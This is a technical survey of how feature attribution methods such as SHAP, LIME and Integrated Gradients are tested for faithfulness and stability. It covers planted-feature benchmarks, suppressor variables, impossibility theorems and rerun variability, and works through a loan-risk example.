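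$$\frac{2\,\mathrm{Cov}(A,B)}{\mathrm{Var}(A)+\mathrm{Var}(B)}$$

If both maps contain only random numbers, their covariance is zero on average and the index is close to zero, so pure noise passes with an excellent score. SHAP's 0.11 has the same problem, since sampling error would lower the correlation even if the weights were unchanged. A tester can measure this effect by running SHAP twice on the unchanged model.

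Binder and colleagues also argue that randomising layers of a network should leave a faithful attribution partly unchanged. Suppose the early layers pass on the missed payment and the debt but not the postcode. Changing the later layers cannot make the postcode matter, so its attribution should be zero before and after they are randomised. Some networks, such as ResNet-34, also have connections that carry signals past the randomised layer. In ResNet-34, the class scores before and after randomising a layer were still clearly correlated.

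The choice of task also affects whether a method passes. An ImageNet photograph usually shows one centred object, and a map that highlights this object may be right for the trained network and still resemble the map for a random one. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) therefore built tasks in which the two maps had to differ. They joined pairs of photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and labelled each pair according to whichever picture belonged to a chosen group of classes. Guided backpropagation highlighted only the espresso for the trained network but both pictures for the random one, so it passed this test. Their evidence is mostly example heat maps, but it is enough to show that the method's earlier failure was partly due to the task. Binder and colleagues also found that guided backpropagation did much better than gradients and Integrated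 Gradients in an occlusion test.

Researchers still run the check on new methods. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) used the version that randomises layers in succession. *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) shuffled the weights of four layers from the top down, from the bottom up and one at a time. Eleven of the twelve rank correlations were between −0.18 and 0.30, but shuffling one layer alone left a correlation of 0.92. The attribution may have missed a change in the model, or shuffling that layer may have hardly changed the model. Comparing the model's outputs before and after the shuffle would help to tell which. The check is good for rejecting a method that ignores the model, but passing it is only weak evidence that the highlighted features are the right ones.

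### Planting a feature

Testing faithfulness requires knowing which features the model uses. Adding an obvious cue to the data isn't enough, because the model may not need it. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) examined an earlier benchmark of dogs and birds in which the background always matched the animal. A model trained on it could classify the pictures accurately from the animal, the background or both, so there was no reason to expect the attribution to highlight only the background. They raise a similar objection to the benchmark in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (Yang, 2019), where a model could ignore an object that was supposed to be important.

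Zhou and colleagues avoid the problem by first making the original features useless. In the lender's case, the steps would be:

1. Replace each past applicant's outcome with the result of a coin flip, so that no existing feature predicts it.
2. Add a column, such as a branch code, that equals the new outcome.
3. Train a model and measure its accuracy on records it hasn't seen.
4. If the accuracy is well above 50%, compute the attributions and see how much of the credit goes to the branch code.

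The third step is to check that the model uses the planted feature. If the tester keeps each original yes-or-no label with probability $r$ and flips it otherwise, a model that ignores the planted feature has an expected accuracy of at most $\max(r, 1-r)$. Such a model could do better by luck on a small test set, but with 200 test records and $r = 0.5$, its chance of reaching 65% is below 1 in 10,000.

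For a set $F$ of planted features, the score in the fourth step is

$$\text{share}(F) = \frac{\sum_{i \in F} |\phi_i|}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} |\phi_i|}$$

If the original features carry no information and the model is nearly perfect, the share should be close to 100%. In an image, $F$ must include every place where the planted feature could have appeared, because a model may recognise one class by a watermark and the other by its absence. An attribution that highlights the corner where the watermark is missing is then correct.

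Zhou and colleagues trained 100 networks to distinguish pairs of similar bird species after assigning the labels at random. For each network, they altered one class's training images in one of five ways: a watermark, blurring, a shift in hue, a change in brightness or pixel noise. Seventy of the networks had a test accuracy above 95%, so they relied almost entirely on the planted change. None of the five attribution methods (gradients, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP) consistently assigned nearly all of the attribution to that change. SHAP did best, assigning an average of 69% to altered regions that covered 40% of the image. A random heat map would have assigned them 40%.

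SHAP's performance varied with the kind of change and was better for more visible watermarks, although people need the most help with faint ones. The methods also often detected a watermark's presence more easily than its absence, so an attribution can mislead someone who wants to know why the model did *not* assign an image to the watermarked class.

In another experiment, the labels stayed partly correlated with the birds, so the original image features alone could predict them with an accuracy of at most $r$. Zhou and colleagues calculated the planted feature's share of the credit using a Shapley game whose payoff was the model's accuracy. For a perfect model, that share is at least $1.5 - r$. If $r$ is 0.8, accuracy is 50% with no information, at most 80% with the original features alone, and 100% whenever the planted feature is available. The planted feature therefore adds 50 points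 if it joins first and at least 20 if it joins second, an average of at least 35 of the 50 points, or 70%. As $r$ rose, SHAP's share for the planted feature clearly fell when that feature was a watermark, but not when it was one of the other image changes. SHAP divides a prediction rather than accuracy, so its share need not match the limit exactly, but it should have followed the trend.

They also tested text models by changing every article in a beer review to "the" or "a" depending on a random label. The models predicted the label with over 97% accuracy. Some researchers read attention weights, which a network uses to combine information from different words, as attributions. The articles received 8.6% of the total attention weight, barely more than their 7.9% share of the words.

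Other groups have since built more test data with known answers. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) lists brain scans with artificial lesions, gender-balanced texts, and images in which only a nonlinear combination of pixels reveals the class.

### Suppressor variables

The designer of synthetic data knows which features are related to the label, but a good model may also use features unrelated to it. Suppose a lender wants to estimate an applicant's own debt $s$ from a credit card balance that also includes work expenses $d$, which the employer will repay. The lender's two features are the balance $x_1 = s + d$ and the expenses $x_2 = d$, so the model $f = x_1 - x_2$ recovers the debt exactly. The simplest example in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) uses the same equations.

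If work expenses are independent of an applicant's own debt, they say nothing about it by themselves. Yet they get a weight of −1, as large as the balance's weight of 1, because they cancel the noise in the balance. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable. In the table, $s$ and $d$ are each 0 or 1 (in thousands of euros), and all four combinations are equally likely:

| Own debt | Work expenses | Balance | Marginal SHAP: balance, expenses | Conditional SHAP: balance, expenses |
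|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0, 0.5 | 0.25, 0.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1, −0.5 | 0.5, 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0, −0.5 | −0.25, −0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −1, 0.5 | −0.5, 0 |
| Mean absolute value | | | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.375, 0.125 |

For the applicant in the first row, marginal SHAP gives all the credit to his expenses, because they are below average while his balance equals the average. Conditional SHAP gives the expenses less credit overall, but still some.

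Haufe and colleagues treat any such credit as an error. They propose a condition called the statistical association property, under which a feature may count as important only if it is statistically related to the label:

$$\text{feature } j \text{ counts as important} \;\Rightarrow\; X_j \not\perp Y$$

They argue that readers of attributions assume this anyway. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a blood marker for a disease. The marker's normal level differs between men and women, although the disease is equally common in both. A good model uses the patient's sex to correct the marker for this difference. A doctor who sees a large attribution for sex may conclude that sex affects the risk of the disease. An auditor could make a similar mistake about a lender, because the lender's model may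 use a protected attribute to remove its influence from another feature.

On the other reading, the credit is correct because the model does use the feature. Raising the number in the expenses field lowers the estimated debt by the same amount. Faithfulness in this sense means that the attribution matches the model's response to changed inputs. Wilming and colleagues describe this reading too, and say that most attribution methods aim to find features that influence the model's decision.

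Haufe and colleagues reply that it isn't clear what "using" a feature means here. If an applicant's real expenses rise, the balance rises with them and the estimate doesn't change. But the attribution describes a change to one field in the form, not a change in the applicant's life. Janzing and colleagues drew the same distinction when arguing for marginal SHAP. The credit for expenses is therefore faithful to the model, and is an error only when someone uses it to draw conclusions about applicants.

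Removal tests can't settle the disagreement, because removing a suppressor makes the model less accurate, which appears to confirm the attribution. The lender would be wrong to delete the work expenses column because those expenses are irrelevant to debt. Without it, the best model's accuracy would fall from 100% to 75%, since it could use the balance to identify debtors among applicants with a balance of 0 or 2 but would do no better than chance on the rest.

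Each feature's covariance with the model's output can be used to find which features are related to the prediction. For linear models, this is called the activation pattern. In the debt example, it is 0.25 for the balance and 0 for the expenses. This measure has the opposite weakness in the original loan model. The postcode and the missed payment both have a covariance of 10.5 with the predicted risk, although the model does not use the postcode.

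Wilming and colleagues compared such measures with SHAP and LIME on 8 × 8-pixel images. The class affected two patches on the left, while a distractor unrelated to the class affected the upper left and upper right. All pixels contained correlated noise. The researchers generated 100 datasets of 1,000 images for each of five signal strengths and trained linear classifiers on them. They scored each attribution method on how well it ranked pixels related to the class above the others, with 0.5 for a random ranking and 1 for a perfect one.

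At the highest signal strength, the classifiers were almost perfectly accurate and the activation pattern's score was close to 1. LIME levelled off at about 0.6, and a version of SHAP that allows for correlated features did moderately well. The scoring counts every suppressor pixel as a mistake, so the low scores don't show that LIME or SHAP misdescribed the classifier.

### Correlated features and the number of features

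Recent tests on tabular data face the same difficulty in defining the right answer. In *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026) add a feature that mixes an existing one with random noise, then reduce the noise towards zero so that the new feature becomes a copy of the old one. They compare the original attributions, with the copy's entry removed, to those computed after merging the two features. The two sets of attributions should converge, but Sengupta and colleagues say SHAP fails this requirement.

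Whether SHAP passes in the loan model depends on the value function. Marginal SHAP passes because the postcode column doesn't affect the credit it gives the missed payment. Conditional SHAP fails because it gives the postcode part of the missed payment's credit. Marginal SHAP would also fail if training had spread the missed payment's weight over both columns, because striking out the postcode would then discard part of the credit.

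Adding more copies makes the conditional result worse. If $k$ columns all equal the missed payment, debt gets 19 points when it joins first and 6 otherwise, and it joins first in one order out of $k+1$. Its attribution is therefore $6 + 13/(k+1)$, and the copies share the rest of the 27 points:

| Columns equal to the missed payment | Debt gets | Each column gets | These columns together get |
|---|---|---|---|
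| 1 | 12.5 | 14.5 | 14.5 |
| 2 | 10.3 | 8.3 | 16.7 |
| 5 | 8.2 | 3.8 | 18.8 |
| 10 | 7.2 | 2.0 | 19.8 |

As copies are added, the missed payment would appear to matter less in a benchmark that scores only the top-ranked column, and more in one that sums the group. LIME and marginal SHAP avoid this effect if the model ignores the copies.

The share used in planted-feature tests also depends on the number of features, even when the features are independent. Suppose the planted feature should get 10 points and the others zero, but sampling error gives each of the others 0.1 points, positive or negative. These errors may cancel in the total, but the share is calculated by adding absolute values. The planted feature's share is therefore 91% with 10 other features, 50% with 100 and 9% with 1,000, although it is far ahead of every other feature in all three cases. Testers should also report the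 planted feature's rank, and use more samples as the number of features grows.

Some benchmarks compare SHAP with a reference attribution instead of planting a known answer. In *Privacy-preserving ground-truth data for evaluating additive feature attribution in regression models*, Islam, Weber and colleagues (2025) generated synthetic records resembling real flight-delay data and trained a boosted tree ensemble on them. Their reference multiplies each feature's value by a weight taken from the model, then rescales the products to add up to the prediction. They report that SHAP does well on this task. They expected LIME to do worse because LIME standardises the feature values and loses their original proportions. The result shows that SHAP agrees with their reference, which is only one possible definition of a correct attribution. For an applicant without a missed payment, such a reference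 would give the missed-payment feature zero, whereas marginal SHAP gives it a negative number.

### From planted features to natural ones

A planted feature is easier to test than a natural one because the tester knows where it is, has removed competing features and has confirmed that the model uses it. A lender's real model may combine a dozen related cues, each with a small effect, and may use some of them only for certain applicants. SHAP's success with watermarks in the bird experiments did not extend to the other planted changes, so it is weak evidence that SHAP would find an unknown kind of flaw.

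A method's failures on a benchmark are more likely than its successes to carry over to real data. If a method misses a watermark that a model depends on almost entirely, there is little reason to trust it with a fainter cue. Haufe and colleagues likewise regard synthetic benchmarks as useful for finding counterexamples but as only partial validation, since no benchmark covers all the conditions in real data. They also cite a controlled study in which attribution methods favoured visually striking parts of images, whether or not those parts carried information about the class. A method with this bias would do well on a benchmark with a bright watermark merely because the watermark stands out.

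More realistic planted features would narrow the gap. Zhou and colleagues suggest using generative models to insert natural-looking objects or phrases instead of artificial marks. They also recommend a "dry run" before any real analysis. Developers train a model that is certain to use a known feature, then apply the planned attribution method to it. The lender would use its real records, with the same type of model, background data and number of samples as in the real analysis, and plant a feature that resembles the suspected fault. If that fault would be a rare code affecting 2% of applicants, the planted feature should also affect 2%.

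The accuracy check then has to use only those applicants, because a model that ignored the code could still be right about most of the other 98%. A dry run also tests only the software's output, not whether a person would notice an unexpected feature in it.

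## What the impossibility theorems rule out

Since 2022, three research groups have published proofs that whole families of attribution methods must fail at certain tasks, even when the attributions are calculated exactly. Tests with planted features can show only that a method failed on particular models. The theorems cover different tasks: predicting how a model responds to a change, finding the features that guarantee a prediction, and showing people how to get a different decision.

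### Predicting the effect of a change

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that an applicant who uses a feature's positive attribution to predict whether lowering that feature would lower the risk may do no better than guessing.

The theorem applies to attribution methods that are complete and linear, including marginal SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the prediction minus the mean prediction over the background data, a property also called the efficiency axiom. It is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of single-feature functions, each feature gets the attribution it would get if its own function were the whole model.

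A model with one feature is enough to show the problem. Suppose the background values are −1, 0 and 1 in equal shares, and the input is $x = 1$:

| Model | Output at −1, 0 and 1 | Attribution at 1 | Slope at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x$ | −1, 0, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $x - 10(x^3 - x)$ | −1, 0, 1 | 1 | −19 |
| $\lvert x - 0.5\rvert + 0.5$ | 2, 1, 1 | −1/3 | 1 |

With a single feature, completeness requires the attribution to equal the output minus the mean output. The first two models agree at all three background values, so every complete method gives the feature an attribution of 1 in both. But raising the feature from 1 to 1.1 raises the first model's output to 1.1 and lowers the second's to −1.21. The third model matches the first at every value above 0.5, but its attribution is negative.

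The proof generalises this construction to any two ways a model might respond near the input, such as rising and falling. For each response, it defines a model that depends only on the feature in question and responds that way within a chosen distance of the input. It then adjusts each model's output at background values further away until both models have the same attribution, so someone who sees only the attribution cannot tell them apart.

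Bilodeau and colleagues state the result in terms of a test that uses the attribution to decide between the two responses. The test's specificity is its lowest probability of being right over all models with the first response, and its sensitivity is the same for the second. The theorem is

$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1$$

A coin flip that ignores the attribution scores 0.5 on each and so reaches the limit.

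The theorem assumes that the feature can vary continuously around the input and that some background values lie outside the neighbourhood in question. It also assumes that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine any response near the input with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size satisfy this, but linear models don't. A lender that knows its model is linear can recover a coefficient exactly by dividing the feature's marginal SHAP value by the feature's distance from its mean. The loan model's features are only ever 0 or 1, so the theorem doesn't cover it either, though Bilodeau and colleagues say the proof extends to discrete features with more than a few values.

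Conditional SHAP is not linear in this sense when features are correlated, since it can give credit to a feature that the model ignores. But the table above still applies to it, because with one feature there is nothing to condition on, and conditional and marginal SHAP are the same.

"No better than guessing" describes the worst models in the class, which training may rarely produce. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also prove an average-case result. They consider models of the form $ax^n - x$ at $x = 1$, with $a$ drawn from a standard normal distribution and a background in which $x^n$ averages between 0.5 and 1. The sign of the attribution disagrees with the sign of the slope for 25% to 50% of these models, which is better than guessing but still a high error rate for such simple functions.

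A zero attribution is equally hard to interpret. For the model $f(x) = x$ at the input 0, the attribution is 0 but the slope is 1. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that concluded from Shapley values near zero that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on a trial's measure of patient survival, but the values alone don't support that conclusion.

### The experiments and the advice to query the model

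Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, five tabular and three of images, to see whether trained models behave like the constructed ones. For 20 test records per dataset, they varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range in either direction. They used the feature's attribution to predict whether raising the feature would increase the output, and the attribution's absolute size to predict whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature.

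SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some tabular tasks, but no method did well on images.

The first task used a large positive attribution as a sign that raising the feature raises the output. This inference fails even for linear models, because a feature's marginal SHAP value has the opposite sign to its coefficient whenever the feature's value is below average. The same problem occurs in the loan model, where an applicant with no missed payment and low debt gets −14 points for the missed-payment feature, although a missed payment would raise the risk by 20.

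This probably also explains why Integrated Gradients generally did better with each feature's minimum as the baseline than with its mean, since a feature's value is never below its minimum. Another weakness of the image tests is that they treated single pixels as features, while the SHAP software blocked out groups of pixels. The experiments are good evidence against a common way of reading attributions, but weaker evidence that a more careful reader could learn nothing from attributions.

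Bilodeau and colleagues advise users to define their question precisely and then run the model on inputs chosen to answer it. To find out what the missed payment does to this applicant's risk, the lender needs only one run with $m$ set to 0.

A continuous feature needs more runs, because the output might change only in a narrow part of the range. Suppose the output changes by at most $L$ for each unit of the feature, and the user wants to detect a change of at least $\varepsilon$ when the feature moves by up to $\delta$. A test that tries $n$ random values in that range never raises a false alarm, and it detects a real change with probability

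$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

With $L = 1$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, five runs give a probability of 92%. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features that can change together. For ten features, such as the pixels of a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that reaching a probability above 90% takes about 20,000 runs. For very small changes, they prove that the gradient alone is enough.

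### Features that guarantee a prediction

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, judge SHAP by a logical definition of feature relevance. They call a set of features sufficient if fixing those features at their current values guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other features take. A feature is relevant to that prediction if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, which is a set that stops being sufficient if any feature is removed. All other features are irrelevant.

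Their smallest example is a classifier with three yes-or-no features. It returns $x_2$ if $x_1$ is 1, and $x_3$ if $x_1$ is 0:

| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If all eight rows are equally likely, the exact SHAP values for two of the inputs are:

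| Input | Output | Minimal sufficient sets | SHAP values of $x_1, x_2, x_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 1) | 0 | $\{x_1, x_2\}$ | −1/4, −3/8, 1/8 |
| (1, 1, 1) | 1 | $\{x_1, x_2\}$ and $\{x_2, x_3\}$ | 0, 3/8, 1/8 |

For the first input, $x_3$ is irrelevant but gets an attribution of 1/8. If it joins the coalition before $x_1$, the classifier's output may still depend on it, and its value of 1 raises the expected output by 1/4. If it joins after $x_1$, it adds nothing. Each case covers half of the joining orders, so the average is 1/8.

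For the second input, $x_1$ is relevant but gets an attribution of zero because its contributions cancel. It adds 1/4 when it joins after $x_2$ and before $x_3$, subtracts 1/4 when it joins after $x_3$ and before $x_2$, and adds nothing in the other orders.

Both failures can occur at the same input. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives an example with two features. The model returns 1 whenever $x_1 = 1$. If $x_1 = 0$, it returns 1.5 when $x_2 = 1$ and −0.5 when $x_2 = 0$. At the input (1, 1), $x_1$ guarantees the output by itself, yet it gets a SHAP value of 0 while $x_2$ gets 0.25. Adding $x_1$ first raises the expected output from 0.75 to 1, adding it second lowers the expected output from 1.25 to 1, and SHAP averages these two changes to 0. The paper also constructs continuous models with the same fault, in answer to the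 criticism that only artificial yes-or-no functions have it.

To see how common such cases are, Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, checked all 65,534 non-constant functions of four yes-or-no features. Each function has 16 possible inputs:

| Failure | Functions where it occurs for at least one input | Share of all inputs |
|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant feature gets a non-zero value | 99.7% | 75% |
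| An irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one | 61.7% | 10% |
| A relevant feature gets zero | 11.9% | 4.1% |
| An irrelevant feature gets a non-zero value and a relevant one gets zero | 4.0% | 0.5% |
| An irrelevant feature has the largest value | 1.9% | 0.2% |

The paper reports the percentages in the first column, which counts a function even if it fails for only one of its 16 inputs. Most of these functions also resemble random tables more than any model a lender would train, so neither column estimates how often SHAP would mislead someone about a real model.

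### Whether logical relevance is the right standard

The dispute is mostly about what a SHAP value should measure. Marques-Silva and Huang judge SHAP by Štrumbelj and Kononenko's claim that a feature with no influence on the prediction gets a SHAP value of zero. The null-player axiom is weaker, because a feature can be logically irrelevant and still change the expected output of some coalitions.

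Huang and Marques-Silva mention that earlier work of this kind could be answered by saying that some methods aim to rank features by importance, not to select a sufficient set. Their example supports that reply. At (1, 0, 1), changing $x_1$ alone changes the output to 1, but if $x_3$ were 0, the same change would leave the output at 0. The "irrelevant" feature $x_3$ therefore matters to anyone trying to change the output, and its positive SHAP value reflects that.

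The answer can also depend on which output the analyst explains. If the lender refuses everyone with a risk above 20, the missed payment guarantees refusal by itself, so debt is irrelevant to the decision. Marginal SHAP gives debt 0 when computed for the decision, which is consistent with this. When computed for the risk score, it gives debt 11 points, which is also reasonable because high debt raises the score.

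The proposed repair keeps the Shapley formula and replaces the value function. *The Explanation Game* (2025) attributes the failures entirely to the usual value function, the model's expected output. The new one is

$$v(S) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if fixing } S \text{ guarantees the prediction} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

For numerical outputs, the user can set a tolerance within which two predictions count as the same. With this function, a feature gets an attribution of zero exactly when it is irrelevant. In the truth table, the three features get 1/2, 1/2 and 0 at the input (1, 0, 1), and 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6 at (1, 1, 1).

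The repaired values no longer show the size or direction of an effect. The risk is exactly 60 only with both a missed payment and high debt, so each feature would get 1/2, although the missed payment adds more to the risk.

The new value functions can also be harder to compute. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) argues that they are at least as hard as the old ones. Huang and Marques-Silva had already pointed out that, for one class of logical circuits, exact SHAP values are easy to compute but deciding whether a feature is relevant is NP-complete. The tool nuSHAP avoids some of this difficulty by checking sufficiency only against a sample of records. A set of features passes if no sampled record contradicts it, which doesn't guarantee that the set is sufficient for every possible input.

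Létoffé and colleagues compared the top five features from nuSHAP and SHAP on 11 datasets and concluded that the rankings were essentially uncorrelated, but their figures are more mixed. On a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical rankings), the average score was 0 for a dataset of handwritten digits and 0.84 for one of iris flowers. The two tools use different value functions, so some disagreement is inevitable, and the comparison cannot show which ranking is more useful.

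### Recourse and continuity

Recourse is a change that a person can make to get a better decision. Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022), in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, treat an attribution as a direction in which to change the input. They call a method recourse sensitive if, whenever the person can make a change that would get a better decision, the attribution points towards one. They also want the attribution to be continuous, so that it changes only slightly when the input changes slightly.

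The function $f(x) = x^2$ shows why the two requirements conflict. Suppose a person wants to raise the output by at least 0.5 and can move $x$ by at most 1. If $x$ is below −0.25, only a move to the left is enough, and if $x$ is above 0.25, only a move to the right is. Between those points, either direction works. The attribution must therefore be negative below −0.25 and positive above 0.25. If it is continuous, it must equal zero somewhere in between, where it gives no direction even though recourse exists.

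Fokkema and colleagues prove that such a function exists for a wide range of goals, including moving to a preferred class and raising a score by a fixed amount. The goal must depend only on the output before and after the change. The person must also have some change available and must not have reached the goal already. The theorem guarantees at least one problematic model for each goal, but doesn't cover every model. Unlike the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues, it allows an attribution to work well for most inputs and fail only where the best direction switches.

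How much an attribution fails depends on the method as well as the model. For $x^2$, SmoothGrad returns $2x$, which fails only at 0. Integrated Gradients does worse on the bell-shaped curve $e^{-x^2}$. With 0 as the baseline, its attribution is negative everywhere except at 0, so it has the wrong sign to the left of the peak, where the curve rises. Dividing the attribution by $x$ gives the average slope from the baseline, which has the correct sign everywhere except at 0.

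Fokkema and colleagues also tested several methods on a program that accepts a profile picture if the person and the background differ enough in brightness. For one rejected picture, LIME, SHAP and the gradient methods all gave every pixel the same value. Making the whole picture lighter or darker would not have changed the contrast, so none of the attributions showed how to get the picture accepted.

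Counterfactual explanations, which show the nearest input with the desired decision, always provide recourse when it is within reach, so the theorem implies that they can change abruptly between similar inputs. Suppose a lender refuses everyone whose two features put them inside a circle. Two applicants on opposite sides of the centre may be almost identical, but their shortest ways out of the circle are in opposite directions. Both get correct advice, and a stability score that penalised the abrupt change would penalise them for it. For this reason, Fokkema and colleagues prioritise recourse over continuity.

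It is possible to have both if the approved region is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two approved points stays inside it. The nearest approved point then moves continuously with the applicant. Linear classifiers have convex approved regions, but few complex models do. A lender could also list several ways to get approval, so that similar applicants see similar lists. Neither remedy deals with changes caused by retraining on correlated features. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) proves a separate theorem about those changes.

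### Whether a Shapley value answers anyone's question

A more general objection is that nobody needs to know a Shapley value. Elizabeth Kumar and three co-authors argue in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* that the game that defines Shapley values doesn't match what people use the values for. They also compare Shapley values with established accounts of what people expect from an explanation, and find that the values fall short. They would restrict the method to narrow settings where the values have a clear interpretation.

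The loan applicant's 16 points for the missed payment illustrate the complaint, because they don't correspond to any change he or the lender could make.

One defence is that the number serves a different purpose, which is to divide the difference between the applicant's risk and the average between its causes in the model. The applicant's risk is 27 points above the average, so the numbers must add up to 27, and the effects of separate changes don't. Bilodeau and colleagues regard that requirement as one source of the trouble, because a meaningful total generally doesn't help to predict the effect of a change. In Lundberg and Lee's experiment, people divided credit much as SHAP does, which suggests that at least some people find this kind of division natural.

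Létoffé and colleagues quote researchers who acknowledge SHAP's limitations but defend it by citing its effectiveness and its contribution to discoveries published in leading journals. They reply that popularity doesn't establish rigour, and that scientists should reassess the most significant conclusions drawn with SHAP. But a discovery that scientists have confirmed by other means doesn't need reassessment on these grounds. It shows that SHAP helped them choose what to investigate, which requires much less of an attribution than proving the conclusion would.

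Some researchers suggest that subject experts should check SHAP's results, but Létoffé and colleagues consider this error-prone for complex models. An expert can recognise an implausible attribution more easily than an unfaithful one. The risk is greater if the model's owner has something to hide. Earlier work cited by Fokkema and colleagues shows that an owner can make a biased model's attributions look innocent.

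## Measuring stability for a fixed model

Fokkema and colleagues showed with the lender's circle that two nearly identical applicants can correctly get very different attributions. But that doesn't justify different attributions when the same software explains the same applicant twice. Testers therefore have to measure separately how much an attribution changes on a rerun and how much it changes when the input changes slightly. Kelodjou and colleagues call the first stability and the second robustness, and note that a method can't be robust without being stable. *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?* (2024) adds that testers can also vary the explainer's settings or the model, but this section keeps the model fixed.

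### Rerunning the explainer on the loan model

Reruns can differ because the explainer draws different background records, different coalitions or both. The loan model has only eight coalitions, so background records are its only source of noise. Its marginal SHAP values are averages of these single-baseline attributions:

| Background record | Share | Missed payment | Debt | Lead of missed payment |
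|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither problem | 40% | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| Same as the applicant | 40% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| High debt only | 10% | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Missed payment only | 10% | 0 | 30 | −30 |
| Average | | 16 | 11 | 5 |

The missed payment leads by 5 points on average, but the lead has a standard deviation of 16.3 points from record to record. With $K$ randomly drawn records, the normal approximation gives the probability that debt comes out ahead as

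$$P(\text{wrong order}) \approx \Phi\!\left(-\frac{5\sqrt{K}}{16.3}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is about 17% for 10 records and 0.1% for 100. (An exact count for 10 records gives 14% for a reversal and another 5% for a tie.) At 17%, two runs name different leading features about 28% of the time, and five runs fail to agree on one about 60% of the time.

A hundred records are enough here because the lead is fairly large compared with its spread. If the lead were 1 point with the same spread, 100 records would give the wrong order 27% of the time, and the lender would need 2,500 records to bring the error rate back to 0.1%.

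### Measuring the difference between two runs

Suppose the first run draws ten records in exactly the right proportions and returns 16, 11 and 0 for the missed payment, debt and postcode. The second run draws the same records except that one with only a missed payment replaces the one with only high debt. It returns 12, 14 and 0. Common measures describe this difference as follows:

| Measure | Formula | Result |
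|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance | $\sqrt{\sum_i (\phi_i - \phi'_i)^2}$ | 5 points |
| Top-$k$ overlap (Jaccard) | $\lvert T_k \cap T'_k\rvert \,/\, \lvert T_k \cup T'_k\rvert$ | 0 for $k=1$, 1 for $k=2$ |
| Spearman rank correlation | $1 - 6\sum_i d_i^2 / (n^3 - n)$ | 0.5 |
| Rank-biased overlap | $(1-p)\sum_{k=1}^{n} p^{k-1} A_k + p^n$ | 0.67 |

$T_k$ and $T'_k$ are the sets of the top $k$ features in the two runs, and $d_i$ is the difference between feature $i$'s ranks in those runs. $A_k$ is the share of the top $k$ features that the runs have in common, and $p = 1 - 1/n$, which gives the top of the list more weight.

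A difference of 5 points may not matter to a developer, but it changes the main reason given to the applicant if the lender's refusal letter names only one.

### Reruns on real data

Hwang and colleagues ran this test on four datasets with five types of model: a decision tree, a random forest, a boosted tree ensemble, a simple neural network and a transformer designed for tabular data. They explained each test record five times, using a different random seed and 100 background records each time, and compared all ten pairs of runs. The official SHAP tutorials also commonly use 100 background records.

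To judge whether a difference was large, they calculated how far apart randomly generated explanations would be. For magnitudes, they randomly divided a total of 0.4 in probability among the features. For rankings, they started from one order and randomly disturbed it twice, with the probability of a ranking with $t$ pairs of features out of order proportional to $q^t$, for $q$ between 0.3 and 0.5. They then counted the pairs of real runs that differed by more than the lowest of these reference distances.

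By Euclidean distance, the share of such pairs rounded to 0% for every dataset and model. The rankings were much less stable, as these results for the transformer with KernelSHAP and random background records show:

| Dataset | Records | Features | Pairs of runs with a different top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 988 | 16 | 28% |
| Diabetes | 392 | 8 | 30% |
| US census income | 45,960 | 8 | 24% |
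| Give Me Some Credit | 45,000 | 10 | 49% |

The contrast with Euclidean distance is partly due to the reference levels. For ten features, the lowest level for magnitudes is about 12.5 percentage points (0.125). Only 6.7% of the borrowers in Give Me Some Credit became seriously delinquent, so many explanations there probably divide only a few points among the features. Two runs could then attribute those points to entirely different features and still differ by less than 12.5 points. The reference level for the top three is so low that any change in the list exceeds it. The percentages in the table therefore show how often the list changed, which is informative without any reference level.

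Many of these changes were larger than a swap between third and fourth place. On Give Me Some Credit, the leading feature differed in 42.9% of pairs, and it varied across the five runs for 67.7% of borrowers. On German Credit and Diabetes, it differed in only 4.4% and 5.9% of pairs.

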